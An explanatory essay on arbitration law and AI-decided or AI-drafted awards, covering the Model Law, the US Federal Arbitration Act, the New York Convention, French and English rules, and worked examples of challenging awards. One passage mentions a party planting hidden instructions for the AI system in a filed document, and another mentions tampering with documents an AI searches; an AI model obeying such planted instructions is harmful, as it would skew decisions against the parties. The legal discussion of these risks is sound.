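# Legal accountability and appeal rights when AI systems make binding decisions

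## What makes a decision binding, and what can follow when it is wrong

Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties to a dispute agree that a person or panel, rather than a court, will decide it, and that the decision, called an award, will bind them. Businesses use it for building contracts, shipping, insurance and cross-border trade, and many companies include it in their customer terms. AI systems now draft some awards for human arbitrators to sign, and a few dispute systems that run on blockchains (shared public ledgers that can also run software) let AI models decide with no human judge. These decisions can be wrong and cost the loser a great deal of money. Legislation that predates these systems mostly determines whether a court will cancel a wrong decision, whether anyone will replace it with a better one, and whether anyone must pay for the loss.

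### From contract to court order

Many countries have modelled their arbitration statutes on the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which the United Nations' trade-law commission adopted in 1985 and amended in 2006 (UNCITRAL, 2008). The United States has an older statute, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, now *Title 9—Arbitration* of the U.S. Code. The two differ in detail but follow the same basic procedure.

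Arbitration starts with an agreement, usually a clause in a contract signed long before the dispute, though parties can also agree to arbitrate a dispute that already exists. If one side sues in court anyway, the other can invoke the agreement, and under Article 8 of the Model Law the judge must then send them to arbitration unless the agreement is void or unworkable. According to Nolo's *Arbitration Basics*, a guide for lay readers, arbitration agreements bind most American consumers, often without their knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth* (1985) that fraud or "overwhelming economic power" can undo an agreement to arbitrate, but treated these as exceptions to a general policy of enforcement.

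Next the parties choose who decides. They may agree on the number of arbitrators and how to appoint them. If they don't, the Model Law provides for three. Each side appoints one, and those two appoint the third. If a side or the two arbitrators fail to make an appointment within thirty days, a court can make it. The American default is a single arbitrator named by a court. Under the Model Law, arbitrators must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, and a party can challenge an appointment on that ground. Because the parties chose a particular person, or at least a way of finding one, they have a grievance if that person hands the decision to someone or something else. Lawyers call this delegation, and it is a long-standing legal objection that is relevant to AI.

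Under the Model Law, the arbitrator or panel (the tribunal) then chooses between an oral hearing and a decision on documents, but it must hold a hearing if a party asks for one, unless the parties have agreed not to have one. Each side must have a full opportunity to present its case and must receive whatever the other files, along with any expert report on which the tribunal may rely. Hearings can take half a day or several months, according to the law firm Stewarts' *What is arbitration?*; small construction disputes often involve no hearing.

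The tribunal's award must be in writing and signed by the arbitrators or a majority of them. It must give reasons unless the parties have agreed otherwise. It must also name the place of arbitration, or legal seat, whose courts can cancel the award. For thirty days a party can ask the tribunal to correct an arithmetic or typing error, but the tribunal cannot use this power to change its decision.

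If the loser doesn't pay, the winner can ask a court for an order enforcing the award. Under Article 35 of the Model Law, courts enforce awards from any country, subject to a short list of exceptions, and the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, commits its member states to much the same. In the United States, the winner has a year to apply, and the court "must grant" the order unless it vacates (cancels), modifies or corrects the award. The winner can then collect as if a judge had decided the case. In some arbitration, the arbitrator's decision is non-binding, as in the court-run process described in the New Jersey Courts' *How does arbitration work?*

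### What the parties give up

A party who agrees to arbitrate gives up the court's procedures and opportunity for review for what the Supreme Court in *Mitsubishi* called the "simplicity, informality, and expedition of arbitration". The law firm Ashurst's *Introduction to International Arbitration* begins its definition with the result, a final and binding outcome. Arbitration is usually private too, but the Model Law has no article on confidentiality, so parties who want it must rely on national law, their contract or the rules of the institution that runs the case. Because of this privacy, outsiders read few awards, so nobody knows how often awards are wrong.

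The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013) shows most clearly how much a party gives up by agreeing to arbitration. John Sutter, a paediatrician, had a contract with a health insurer that sent all disputes to a single arbitrator. He claimed that the insurer had underpaid him and other doctors, and he wanted to bring a group claim for all of them. The contract did not mention group claims, but the arbitrator read it as allowing them, and the insurer asked the courts to cancel that ruling. All nine justices refused because the arbitrator had interpreted the contract, even if he had done so wrongly. "The potential for those mistakes is the price of agreeing to arbitration," Justice Kagan wrote. The Court did not endorse the arbitrator's reading, and two justices wrote separately that they would have had little trouble finding it wrong if they had been deciding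 the question afresh.

In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court held that parties who use the Federal Arbitration Act's fast track cannot add a wider right of appeal by contract, because the Act's grounds for cancelling or correcting an award are exclusive. A landlord and a tenant had agreed that the district court must correct any award that rested on an error of law. The arbitrator ruled for the tenant, the district court found a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then ruled for the landlord. Justice Souter relied on the text of the Act, but also reasoned that full appeals would turn arbitration into a prelude to a slower court case. This dispute was an example, since it grew from a notice that the tenant gave in 2001 and was still open in March 2008. Justice Stevens, in dissent, replied that Congress had passed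 the Act to make courts honour such agreements, and that this one was reasonable and fairly negotiated. The majority left open whether parties could get wider review under state law.

Parties who give up the right to appeal by choosing arbitration have not gained as much speed as they hoped. In Law360 (2025), the lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler describe more than a decade of complaints about adversarial tactics, over-lawyering and arbitrators who manage their cases too passively, and they present AI as an answer. If AI makes the first decision faster but review stays just as narrow, the outcome may depend even more on whoever or whatever makes that decision.

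### Cancelling, replacing and compensating

People who say they want to "appeal" an award often mean one of three different things. Suppose, for example, that Ana owns a café and hires a builder to refit the kitchen. Their contract sends disputes to one arbitrator, who decides on documents alone. They disagree about leaking pipes, and the arbitrator orders Ana to pay the builder €20,000. Ana lives in a state that applies the Model Law to both domestic and international disputes.

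If the arbitrator relied on an engineer's report that Ana never received and so could not answer, she can ask a court at the seat to set the award aside ("vacate" in the United States, "annul" in France and Quebec). She has three months and must show one of a short list of defects, most of which concern consent, procedure or the limits of the arbitrator's authority. If she succeeds, the award is cancelled, but the court does not decide whether the pipes leaked or who owes what. The dispute is open again, Ana may lose it a second time, and the arbitrator owes her nothing. The court can instead pause the case and let the arbitrator repair the defect, for instance by sending her the report and reading her reply. If the builder tries to collect from her bank account abroad, a court there may refuse to enforce the award on similar grounds, but that refusal does not cancel the award anywhere else.

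Suppose the procedure was faultless but the arbitrator misread the warranty. In most places no court will cancel the award for that, although some legal systems allow a challenge on a point of law. Ana's contract, however, adopts rules that permit an appeal to a second private panel, which reads the warranty correctly and cuts the sum to €5,000. No court has cancelled the award, and nobody compensates Ana for the months she lost because of the error.

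In a third version, the contract allows no appeal, the procedure was sound, and Ana's own lawyer forgot to file the photographs of the leak. The award stands and she must pay the full €20,000, but she may have a negligence claim against the lawyer. If she can prove that the photographs would have won the case, she recovers her loss from the lawyer and the builder keeps the money. This is liability, which leaves the decision in place and moves its cost to someone else.

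Ana would find it much harder to recover from the arbitrator. Many legal systems grant arbitrators immunity from suits over their decisions, and often extend it to the institutions that appoint them. The Model Law contains no rule on arbitrators' own liability. Its only provision on liability for a wrong order, Article 17 G, applies to the parties. Under it, a party that asked for a temporary order, such as a freeze on assets, must pay the costs and damages the order caused if the tribunal later finds that it should not have granted it. When AI contributes to the award, the loser has more possible defendants, including the company that built the system, but still needs a legal ground for a claim against each of them.

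### How much of the deciding AI does

Suppose next that Ana's arbitrator uses AI. At the light end of the range, he uses a research tool to find cases on warranties or summarise the file, then reads the material and makes up his own mind. Few practitioners object to this. *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a panel of lawyers who accepted AI for administrative and similar tasks but not for the ultimate decision. In the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey with the legal research company Jus Mundi, arbitration professionals who used AI regularly trusted it significantly more than those who did not. This could be because use builds trust, as the title implies, or equally because people who already trust AI use it more. The association also has AI products to promote. A well-known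 problem with using AI for research is the hallucinated authority, a court decision or other text that the AI cites but that does not exist.

Having the system draft the award goes further. The arbitrator decides that Ana must pay, then gives the system his conclusion and reasons to write up. The judgment is in principle still wholly his, but the draft may include reasons he never considered, and he may be tempted to adopt them because they read well.

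The order reverses when the system proposes the decision. It drafts a complete award, including the outcome, from both sides' documents, and the human starts from that draft. The best-known institutional system of this kind is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews, edits and signs each draft. Awards from all the arrangements so far are AI-assisted awards, since a human signs them and is supposed to have judged the merits.

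In the most automated form of arbitration, no human judges the merits, and the law may not count the AI's decision as an award. The systems that work this way are mostly blockchain-based. Their software can also hold the disputed money and pay it out, so the winner may never need a court to enforce the decision, and the loser misses the stage at which a judge would ordinarily look at it.

An arbitrator's signature does not settle where on this range an award belongs. In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026), Federico Ast, who founded the blockchain dispute platform Kleros, argued that signing an AI draft without weighing the merits is the same as giving the case to an intern and signing the result, which deprives the parties of the judgment they paid for. Pietro Ortolani, a law professor at Radboud University, compared the problem to the long-running argument over tribunal secretaries,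 the assistants who sometimes write much of an award. He thought the threshold for refusing enforcement on this ground was very high, though some legal systems leave room for it. A Canadian court has already set aside an award because the arbitrator relied on AI hallucinations. Without such a glaring error, a careful award and a rubber-stamped one can look identical, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raised the question of how anyone would then detect that the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI.

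### What the evidence can show

Statutes, treaties and arbitration rules show what the law permits. The Model Law and the New York Convention do not mention AI, however, so lawyers have to infer how they apply to it from words the drafters chose with human arbitrators in mind. Court rulings show how judges apply those words in actual disputes, but they are a skewed sample because they cover only awards that the loser had some ground to challenge and could afford to. Few rulings so far concern AI, and the Canadian case involved a domestic award, so the court did not apply the New York Convention.

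Systems in use are the best source on what human reviewers see and when a person can change the result. Most descriptions of these systems come from their operators, who have reasons to stress the human's role, and a description of a review step doesn't prove that reviewers use it well. Measuring error requires experiments. Researchers can give the same case to AI models and human judges, change one fact that should or should not matter, and count how often the outcome changes. They can also plant a mistake in a draft and see whether the human reviewer catches it. The cases are usually simplified, and the decisions have no real consequences for anyone. Surveys record what lawyers and the public believe about AI decisions, which matters for whether people will agree to them but is a poor guide to how often the decisions are right.

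## Whether the law lets a machine make an award

Suppose that Ana and her builder had sent their dispute about the leaking pipes to an AI system, with no human arbitrator, and that the system had ordered Ana to pay €20,000. If she refused, the builder would have to go to court, and the judge would need to decide whether the system's decision was an award. If it was, Ana could resist it only on the few grounds that apply to any award. Otherwise, the builder would have to sue her for breaking her promise to accept the result. David L. Evans, a Boston lawyer, notes in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026) that start-ups already market AI systems with the promise of binding decisions without meaningful human oversight. A few countries require arbitrators to be human, but the most important legal texts do not address the point.

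### The treaty's silence

The New York Convention has the widest reach of these texts, and it does not define an arbitrator. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), Article I covers disputes "between persons, whether physical or legal", but the Convention does not similarly specify what kind of person may decide them. An award may come from arbitrators "appointed for each case" or from "permanent arbitral bodies", and no article requires either to consist of humans.

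In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's debate on AI-assisted awards, Federico Ast and Pietro Ortolani both began with this omission. Ast founded Kleros, a blockchain arbitration company, so he has a business interest in a generous reading. He reads the Convention as requiring a binding decision by a competent tribunal under a valid agreement, and he thinks an award gets its legitimacy from fair procedure and the parties' consent. He argued that the real danger of machine-written reasons is that they may have no basis in the evidence, which can equally happen when a senior law partner writes them. He also thought a ban on machine authorship would be unworkable because every word processor now offers AI drafting.

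Ast suggested that the drafters may not have required arbitrators to be human because this seemed obvious in the 1950s. That explanation undercuts his argument, because if the drafters never imagined any other kind of arbitrator, their silence is weak evidence that they meant to allow one.

Ortolani reached the same reading by a different argument. Some national laws let companies serve as arbitrators, so it is hard to argue that arbitration everywhere is limited to natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies and other "legal persons"). But he thought this freedom had little practical value. Companies hardly ever serve as arbitrators, and a rule that allows them may not cover AI systems, which have no legal personality. Many national statutes plainly require a human. He also said AI was still far from able to replace an arbitrator in a complex case. He offered no measurements for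 this last claim, and it could become outdated even if the legal obstacles remain.

Sophie Nappert, an independent arbitrator in London, objected to reading the text so literally. She sees the Convention as a means of protecting the rule of law, and she draws on a school of legal philosophy which holds that people want to live under thoughtful rule rather than rigid, mechanical rule. On that view, every award has a human element that AI can perhaps enhance but cannot replace. She also argued that legal reasoning depends on knowledge, that knowledge requires someone who knows, and that it is doubtful whether an AI system knows anything.

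Nappert's argument may explain why a losing party would feel cheated by a machine's decision, but it is hard to find in the Convention. Parties can agree to do without reasons, so arbitration already allows awards that show no reasoning. The human element would have to lie in the act of deciding, and no article of the Convention directs a court to look for it there. She put the point cautiously, as a valid argument rather than settled law.

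Matthias Lehmann, in *The New York Convention's Borderline*, supplies some of the textual support that her case lacks. Article V refers to notice "of the appointment of the arbitrator", and Article IV requires a "duly authenticated" original of the award, which is hard to reconcile with an award that no particular person made. Lehmann regards these as superficial obstacles. His main argument is that the articles, read together, show that the member states in 1958 had in mind one or more people searching for a just and fair decision. He thinks a language model does something different, because it predicts what arbitrators would probably write from what they have written before.

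He admits that human judges often give formal reasons that hide their real motives, so he does not rest his case on the poor quality of AI explanations. He limits his conclusion to the systems that existed when he wrote, and his main example is ChatGPT. Models are now much more capable, and a court might find it harder to dismiss their reasoning as imitation. Lehmann's test would still exclude them, because it requires a human arbitrator to form a personal opinion on the case.

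If he is right, states that want machine-made awards must amend the Convention or write a new one. The participants in the debate saw no need to rewrite it. Ortolani doubted that governments wanted to do so, and warned that during years of ratification some member states could be under the old version and others under a new one. He thought a non-binding recommendation on how to interpret the existing text was more realistic. *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?*, another post on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, expresses more doubt that the present wording is adequate. It argues that earlier technology only helped to manage cases, whereas AI now generates the substance of awards, and the Convention gives courts no clear way to evaluate this material.

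### Countries that require a human

France has one of the clearest rules. *Article 1450* of the Code of Civil Procedure (Légifrance, 2011) allows only a natural person ("une personne physique") in full possession of their rights to act as arbitrator. If the parties name a legal person, such as a company or an arbitration centre, it can only organise the arbitration. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, applied the article in a dispute over a commercial court's appointment of an organisation as arbitrator.

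When the French government proposed to reform its arbitration law, the only change it suggested to the natural-person rule was to specify that the rights an arbitrator must have are civic and civil ones (Ministère de la Justice, *Consultation publique sur le projet de décret réformant le droit de l'arbitrage*, 2025). Officials explained that the provision helps to guarantee an arbitrator's integrity. They had in mind people who had lost their rights as a criminal penalty, and did not mention machines. The reform became law as a decree of 6 August 2026. The ministry's *Circulaire de présentation du décret n° 2026-741 du 6 août 2026* (2026) summarises the decree article by article and lists no change to the natural-person rule. The decree does allow electronic awards, and it adds to the code a definition of an award as the act by which the tribunal finally decides all or part of the dispute.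 An AI system can therefore help to write a French domestic award, but it cannot serve as the tribunal.

The rule covers only domestic arbitration. Légifrance's *Article 1506* (2011) lists the domestic provisions that also apply to international cases, and Article 1450 is not among them. According to Evans, parties to an international arbitration in France can appoint a legal entity as arbitrator. It is unclear whether they could appoint an AI system because, as Ortolani pointed out, software is not a legal entity either.

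Evans quotes similar rules from Article 1023 of the Dutch arbitration law and from Portugal's statute, which both require arbitrators to be natural persons with legal capacity. According to Ortolani, if the seat is in a country like these, a court there could set a machine's decision aside or treat it as though it had never existed. Courts elsewhere could then refuse to enforce it, because the Convention lets them refuse an award that a court at the seat has cancelled, so the treaty's silence would help the winner little.

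Most countries have neither banned machine arbitrators nor authorised them. Evans cites Robert Walters's survey of 11 jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Singapore, India and the United States, which found none that clearly provides for a robot arbitrator. Evans treats this as part of an international consensus, but the survey is weaker evidence than that, because a legislature that never considered robots has not forbidden them.

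### The American statute

The Federal Arbitration Act does not define "arbitrator" or require an arbitrator to be a natural person. If the parties' own method of choosing one fails, a court can appoint "an arbitrator or arbitrators or umpire", who then acts as if "he or they" had been named in the contract. Arbitrators can "summon in writing any person to attend before them" as a witness. The grounds for cancelling an award include "corruption, fraud, or undue means", "evident partiality", "misconduct", and cases in which "the arbitrators exceeded their powers".

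Evans argues that no court can confirm an AI-decided award under this statute, even if both parties wanted one. In *Loper Bright* (2024), a case about government agencies, the Supreme Court held that a statute's meaning is fixed when the legislature enacts it. Evans reasons that a judge must therefore ask what "arbitrator" meant in 1925. *Black's Law Dictionary* of 1910 defined the word as "a private, disinterested person, chosen by the parties", and Webster's dictionary of 1913 also specified a person. Another federal statute extends the word "person" to companies in some contexts, but Evans replies that companies can act only through human beings.

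Evans argues that the grounds for cancelling an award make no sense when applied to an algorithm, which cannot take a bribe, conceal a friendship with one side or wilfully ignore evidence. But an algorithm can invent citations, or disadvantage a whole class of claimants because of its training data. Evans calls this a "vacatur gap", because courts would have no power to correct the errors that machines are likely to make. He also raises a constitutional concern, since the Supreme Court has accepted decisions by people other than federal judges partly because federal judges keep some power to review them.

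The dictionaries are good evidence of what Congress had in mind, but some of the other evidence is weaker. Evans cites section 9 of the Act as requiring awards to be in writing and "signed by the arbitrators", but section 9 has no such requirement. The phrase comes from section 7, where it concerns summonses to witnesses. He relies on the pronouns in section 5, but that section also uses "himself" for the parties, who are often companies. He also borrows the "major questions" doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, though he concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to agencies.

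The vacatur gap is also narrower than he suggests. The first ground in section 10 covers an award "procured by" fraud, and its wording does not require the fraud to be the arbitrator's. It would seem to cover a party who planted hidden instructions for the AI system in a document. Section 11 lets a court correct an "evident material miscalculation of figures" without finding anyone at fault. Mostly ordinary error remains beyond review, and under *Oxford Health* a human arbitrator's serious mistakes in reading a contract stand too. Bias is a harder problem because a human arbitrator's favouritism gives the loser a recognised ground for challenge, while a skew in a system's training data may not.

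Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, reach the opposite conclusion from the same statute. They treat it as a law about contracts, which lets parties settle a dispute in unconventional ways as long as both agree. In their view, it does not matter whether an AI system is a person or whether anyone can hold it liable. They argue that third parties have no right to stop informed and sensible adults from choosing an AI arbitrator on the grounds that it lacks empathy or might discriminate. Their definition of an AI arbitrator requires it to deliver results satisfactory to the parties, which is an odd test because arbitration usually disappoints one of them. Their argument is persuasive for two companies that negotiated the arbitration clause, but much less so for customers whose consent consists of accepting standard terms they never read.

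Evans responds to a more historical version of this argument in the second part of his article (*The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*, September–October 2026). Imre Szalai, a law professor, has shown that merchants' organisations drafted the 1925 Act to obtain efficient decisions, and argues that its open approach to arbitration is broad enough to include AI. Evans replies that the merchants wanted efficiency specifically through arbitration by humans. Two parties who agreed to flip a coin or follow an astrologer would be bound by their contract, he argues, but a court could not confirm the result as an award. He also invokes *Hall Street*, reasoning that if parties cannot add grounds of review to the Act by contract, they cannot enlarge its definition of an arbitrator.

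The coin is an easy case because it ignores the evidence. An AI system that reads both sides' documents and gives reasons is much closer to what arbitrators do. Evans answers that deciding whether someone acted reasonably or in good faith takes moral judgment, which he does not think a machine can exercise. He argues that a robot that chops and heats food may count as a chef because outsiders can measure the result, but that an arbitrator's work has no comparable measure. Judges who doubt his account of what AI systems can do could still accept his point about the dictionaries.

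Evans cites no ruling in which an American court has faced an award made by AI alone, so parties who choose one are relying on an untested reading of the statute. Even if Evans is right, the winner could still enforce the decision by suing on the contract. In a note, he reports that David Horton, another law professor, agrees that the federal Act covers only decisions by a person but concludes that state law covers decisions by AI, so each state could choose whether to permit robot arbitration. Evans himself wants Congress to decide.

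### What the parties' consent can cure

The Convention sets out two kinds of grounds for refusing to enforce an award. Article V(1) covers defects in matters such as notice, procedure and the tribunal's authority. A court may refuse on these grounds only if the losing party asks it to and proves the defect, so a party can agree in advance not to raise them. Under Article V(2), a court may refuse without being asked if it finds that its own law does not allow arbitration of the subject or that enforcement would violate public policy. The parties cannot waive these grounds, which protect the enforcing state.

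Nappert argued that an agreement to let AI decide is valid, subject to mandatory law, but can override only Article V(1). Ast would give consent more weight. He argued that if sophisticated parties made a genuine and informed choice before the dispute, courts should not use public policy to second-guess it, though they could use it to protect people who did not understand what they were accepting. That exception could be very large, because many consumers are bound by arbitration clauses they never noticed. Ortolani thought the answer depended on the governing law, since mandatory rules, possibly including the EU AI Act, may prevent parties from handing the whole decision to a machine.

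Evans's and Lehmann's arguments imply a further limit on consent. Article V lists reasons for refusing to enforce an award. If a machine's decision is not an award, the winner has nothing to enforce under the Convention, whatever objections the loser waived. An agreement also cannot make software the natural person that French or Dutch law requires.

It is uncertain how far public policy would bar enforcement of awards made by AI. *Public Policy and the Enforcement of AI-Generated Arbitral Awards* (2025) concludes that three concerns are significant obstacles: the requirement that arbitrators be natural persons, the need for reasons, and the risk of algorithmic bias. The first may be less of an obstacle in France. Because France does not impose its natural-person rule on its own international arbitrations, it would have trouble presenting the rule as a fundamental value that foreign awards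 must respect.

Ortolani also described a clause that would test these limits by requiring human arbitrators to turn an AI system's output into an award without altering its substance. Ast's objection to rubber-stamping would not apply, because a human would sign the award and nobody would be deceived. Ortolani compared the result to a consent award, in which arbitrators record a settlement the parties have reached. He noted that the comparison is imperfect because the terms would come from a machine rather than from the parties.

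Lehmann rejects such arrangements as an evasion of the law, because an arbitrator who certifies a result that came from elsewhere has not decided the dispute. If a signature were enough, he argues, anything could become an award. He gives an example from Mexico, where two parties submitted a dispute over a rental contract to Kleros and three jurors decided it. On 27 November 2020 a human arbitrator copied their decision into an award, which a court in Jalisco agreed to enforce six months later. But the jurors were people, so the case is not a precedent for a machine's decision.

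A clause like Ortolani's would also fail Evans's test for awards that combine human and AI work, because it removes the arbitrator's freedom to change anything. The test requires the arbitrator to review the system's output instead of accepting it automatically, to have the expertise and evidence to evaluate it, to be free to reject or change it, and to take personal responsibility for the result. It also excludes less obvious cases, such as an arbitrator who has no time to read the file or whose institution discourages departures from the AI draft.

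### Proposals and guidelines

*The Algorithmic Arbitrator* (2026), an article in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, proposes separate tracks for awards decided by humans and awards decided by AI. On the first, arbitrators remain fully responsible for the facts, legal reasoning and signed award, and use AI for work such as translation, document handling and drafting. They must disclose this use, and both sides must have equal access. On the second, a certified AI system decides the merits. The article recommends this only for pilot schemes covering highly structured, low-value disputes that arise in large numbers. The parties would have to consent explicitly, the operators could not alter the system's configuration, and a human would check that the process was lawful and fair.

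On both tracks, the award would come with a file showing courts which tools and versions were used, along with sealed logs and a record of anything that went wrong. The logs would help reveal tampering, such as corruption of the documents the system searches. According to the article, however, these records cannot guarantee that the decision was correct, or even that the log is complete.

On the second track, the human would check legality and fairness without deciding the merits, so the scheme would not satisfy Evans, Lehmann or a natural-person statute. Choosing small, standard disputes limits the harm from an error, but many of these disputes arise from standard contracts, where consent is often weakest. Evans's proposed legislation would not let a standard-form clause count as consent to an AI arbitrator, and he would consider excluding some disputes altogether, including employment discrimination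 and civil rights claims. A pilot that followed both proposals would need customers to opt in separately, perhaps after the dispute had begun.

Professional bodies have so far kept to the first track. The London-based Chartered Institute of Arbitrators issued a guideline in 2025 that, as Evans quotes it, tells arbitrators not to "relinquish their decision-making powers to AI". Arbitrators may use AI to process information as long as they exercise independent judgment. The American Arbitration Association's 2025 guidance likewise tells arbitrators to use AI "as a support tool, not as a substitute". Both documents are advisory, so an arbitrator who ignores them has not necessarily broken any law. They may still influence judges deciding whether an arbitrator's use of AI was acceptable.

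India has gone further, though only for its courts. On 3 June 2026, a committee of its Supreme Court published draft regulations that would bar AI from deciding cases or predicting bail outcomes but let judges use it for research, drafting and translation (Bar and Bench, *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*, 2026). The draft covers every court in the country, as well as tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases (LawStreet, 2026). The public had until 20 June to comment (Bakshi, *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*, 2026). Even after adoption, the rules would take effect only on dates that the Supreme Court and each High Court announce (The Leaflet, *The Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

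The draft does not govern private arbitration, and two Indian lawyers, Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma, advise against copying it wholesale. In *Beyond the Courtroom* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2026), they welcome its central principle, that AI must stay "strictly subservient to human judgment" and that a human alone is accountable for the decision. But a court is a single public institution, whereas arbitration involves lawyers, arbitrators and administering bodies with different duties and uses for AI. They add that existing arbitration guidelines define only in general terms where assistance ends and adjudication begins. They also warn that careless use of AI may never come to light because arbitration is confidential.

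## Grounds for overturning an award, and appeals agreed in advance

Courts have little room to cancel an award, or refuse to enforce it, simply because the decision was wrong. Of the four main texts, only the English Arbitration Act lets a court review whether the arbitrators got the law right, and none lets it reconsider the facts. A party who objects to a machine's part in an award has to base the objection on a ground that courts already recognise.

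### The grounds and the deadlines

Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, reproduced in Justia's *Same; vacation; grounds; rehearing* (2024), allows a court to vacate an award on four grounds. The first is that a party obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means, and the second is that an arbitrator showed evident partiality or corruption. The third is that the arbitrators refused to hear important evidence or committed other misbehaviour that prejudiced a party's rights. The fourth is that they exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they produced no final and definite award.

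Article 34 of UNCITRAL's Model Law lists the grounds in more detail. A court can set aside an award if the loser proves that a party lacked legal capacity, that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that she had no proper notice or was otherwise unable to present her case, that the award decides matters the parties never submitted, or that the tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. The court can also set the award aside without proof from either side if its own law does not allow arbitration of the subject or if the award conflicts with public policy. An application to set aside is the only recourse the article allows, which an UNCITRAL explanatory note presents as an improvement on national laws that offered several kinds.

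Under Article V of the New York Convention, courts in other countries where the winner tries to collect can refuse to enforce an award on most of the same grounds. They can also refuse if the award is not yet binding or if a court at the seat has set it aside.

England's Arbitration Act 1996 gives parties three ways to contest an award. Section 67 covers cases where the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, for example because the parties never agreed to arbitrate or the tribunal was not properly constituted. A challenge to an award made by an AI system alone would probably start there. Section 68 covers "serious irregularity", such as unfair procedure, excess of powers, failure to deal with an issue, or fraud, and the losing party must also show substantial injustice. Courts treat it as a last resort. According to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Serious Irregularity* (2025), an article on a High Court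 case between an accountancy firm and a Mr Wynter, a party must first exhaust other remedies, such as asking the tribunal to clarify the award. Section 69 allows an appeal on a question of law.

| Text | What the court can do | Main grounds | Ordinary mistake | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Arbitration Act, sections 10 and 11 | Cancel the award or correct limited errors | Fraud or corruption; evident partiality; misconduct; excess of powers | Not a ground, apart from an evident miscalculation or similar slip | Three months from filing or delivery of the award |
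| Model Law, Article 34 | Cancel the award, or pause so that the tribunal can repair it | Invalid agreement; no chance to present the case; matters outside the dispute; wrong tribunal or procedure; public policy | Not a ground | Three months from receipt |
| New York Convention, Article V | Refuse enforcement in one country | Much the same, plus awards that are not binding or that the seat's courts have cancelled | Not a ground | None in the treaty; the loser objects when the winner applies |
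| English Arbitration Act 1996, sections 67 to 69 | Cancel the award or send it back; under sections 67 and 69, also change it | No jurisdiction; serious irregularity; error of law | Law only, under strict conditions | 28 days, usually from the date of the award |

In the United States, the losing party must serve notice on the other side within the period allowed. Most American courts will not let a loser who missed that deadline raise the same grounds when the winner later applies to confirm the award. Under the Model Law, if a party requests a correction, the three months start only once the tribunal has dealt with the request. *The Time Limit to Set Aside an Award Under Article 34(3)*, a comparative study, notes that the article does not appear to let courts extend the period, although some exceptional decisions in Asia suggest that they can.

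The English limit is the harshest. The 28 days run from the date of the award, normally the day the last arbitrator signed it, unless there has been a private appeal or a material request for correction. The tribunal can withhold the award until its fees are paid, so the loser may not see it until some of that time has passed. The *Arbitration Act 2025*, which amended the 1996 Act with effect from 1 August 2025, clarified when the period starts but did not lengthen it, and the law firm CYK expects the courts to remain strict (*Arbitration Update*, 2026). Someone who suspects that an AI system invented part of the reasoning may have less than four weeks to check the citations, find a lawyer and file.

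### A $90,000 claim in four versions

Suppose Marta, who runs a small ceiling installation firm, claims $90,000 from a main contractor for extra work, and their contract sends the dispute to one human arbitrator. He has an AI system draft the award, then signs the draft, which gives her nothing. Her chances of overturning the award depend on what went wrong and on whether the seat of the arbitration is in the United States, England or a Model Law country.

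The New York Convention will probably not help Marta. It protects a losing party when the winner tries to collect money, and the contractor has no money to collect from her. She could use Article V only if the contractor asked a foreign court to recognise the award in order to block a new claim there. Otherwise she needs a court at the seat of the arbitration to cancel the award.

In the simplest version, the AI misread a clause. The contract gave Marta thirty days from the end of the extra work to ask for payment. The AI's draft award counted from the start of the work and rejected her claim as late, and the arbitrator did not notice. In the United States she will almost certainly lose a challenge to the award, because under *Oxford Health* courts leave even a serious misreading alone if the arbitrator was interpreting the contract. Her best argument is that he wasn't interpreting it, because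 he only signed what the AI had drafted. If she could prove this, courts would no longer have that reason to defer to him, and she could argue that he exceeded his powers by delegating his decision. The argument is largely untested, and she would need evidence of how he worked.

A Model Law court would also reject her challenge unless she could prove the same thing. She has a real chance in England, because English law treats the meaning of a contract as a question of law, and a mistake about when a period starts may be obvious enough for a section 69 appeal. The court would probably send the case back, since the arbitrator never worked out what the extra work was worth.

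Now suppose that the AI read the clause correctly but rejected the claim based on an appeal court decision that does not exist. If the contractor never cited this decision, Marta had no chance to point out that it was fake, so she can complain about procedure as well as law. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog post about enforcing AI-assisted awards makes this argument under Article V, and the Model Law has a matching ground. However, arbitrators may do their own legal research, so she has a stronger case if the invented decision introduced a rule that neither side had discussed. If real cases support the same conclusion, a court could find that the invented one made no difference. Her chances in a Model Law country are reasonable, and a Quebec court has already cancelled an award over invented authorities.

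In England, Marta would have to show that the false citation caused her substantial injustice. The arbitrator could make her challenge easier by admitting the error, because section 68 covers irregularities that the tribunal admits. She could also try to appeal under section 69 if the invented case led him to get the law wrong.

Marta's chances are worse in the United States, where a judge may regard the fake citation as bad legal reasoning, which is not a ground for vacating an award. She could argue that the arbitrator misbehaved and prejudiced her rights by signing the award without checking it. If the fake case came from the contractor's brief, she could also allege fraud or undue means, but a lawyer who carelessly trusted a chatbot probably did not commit fraud.

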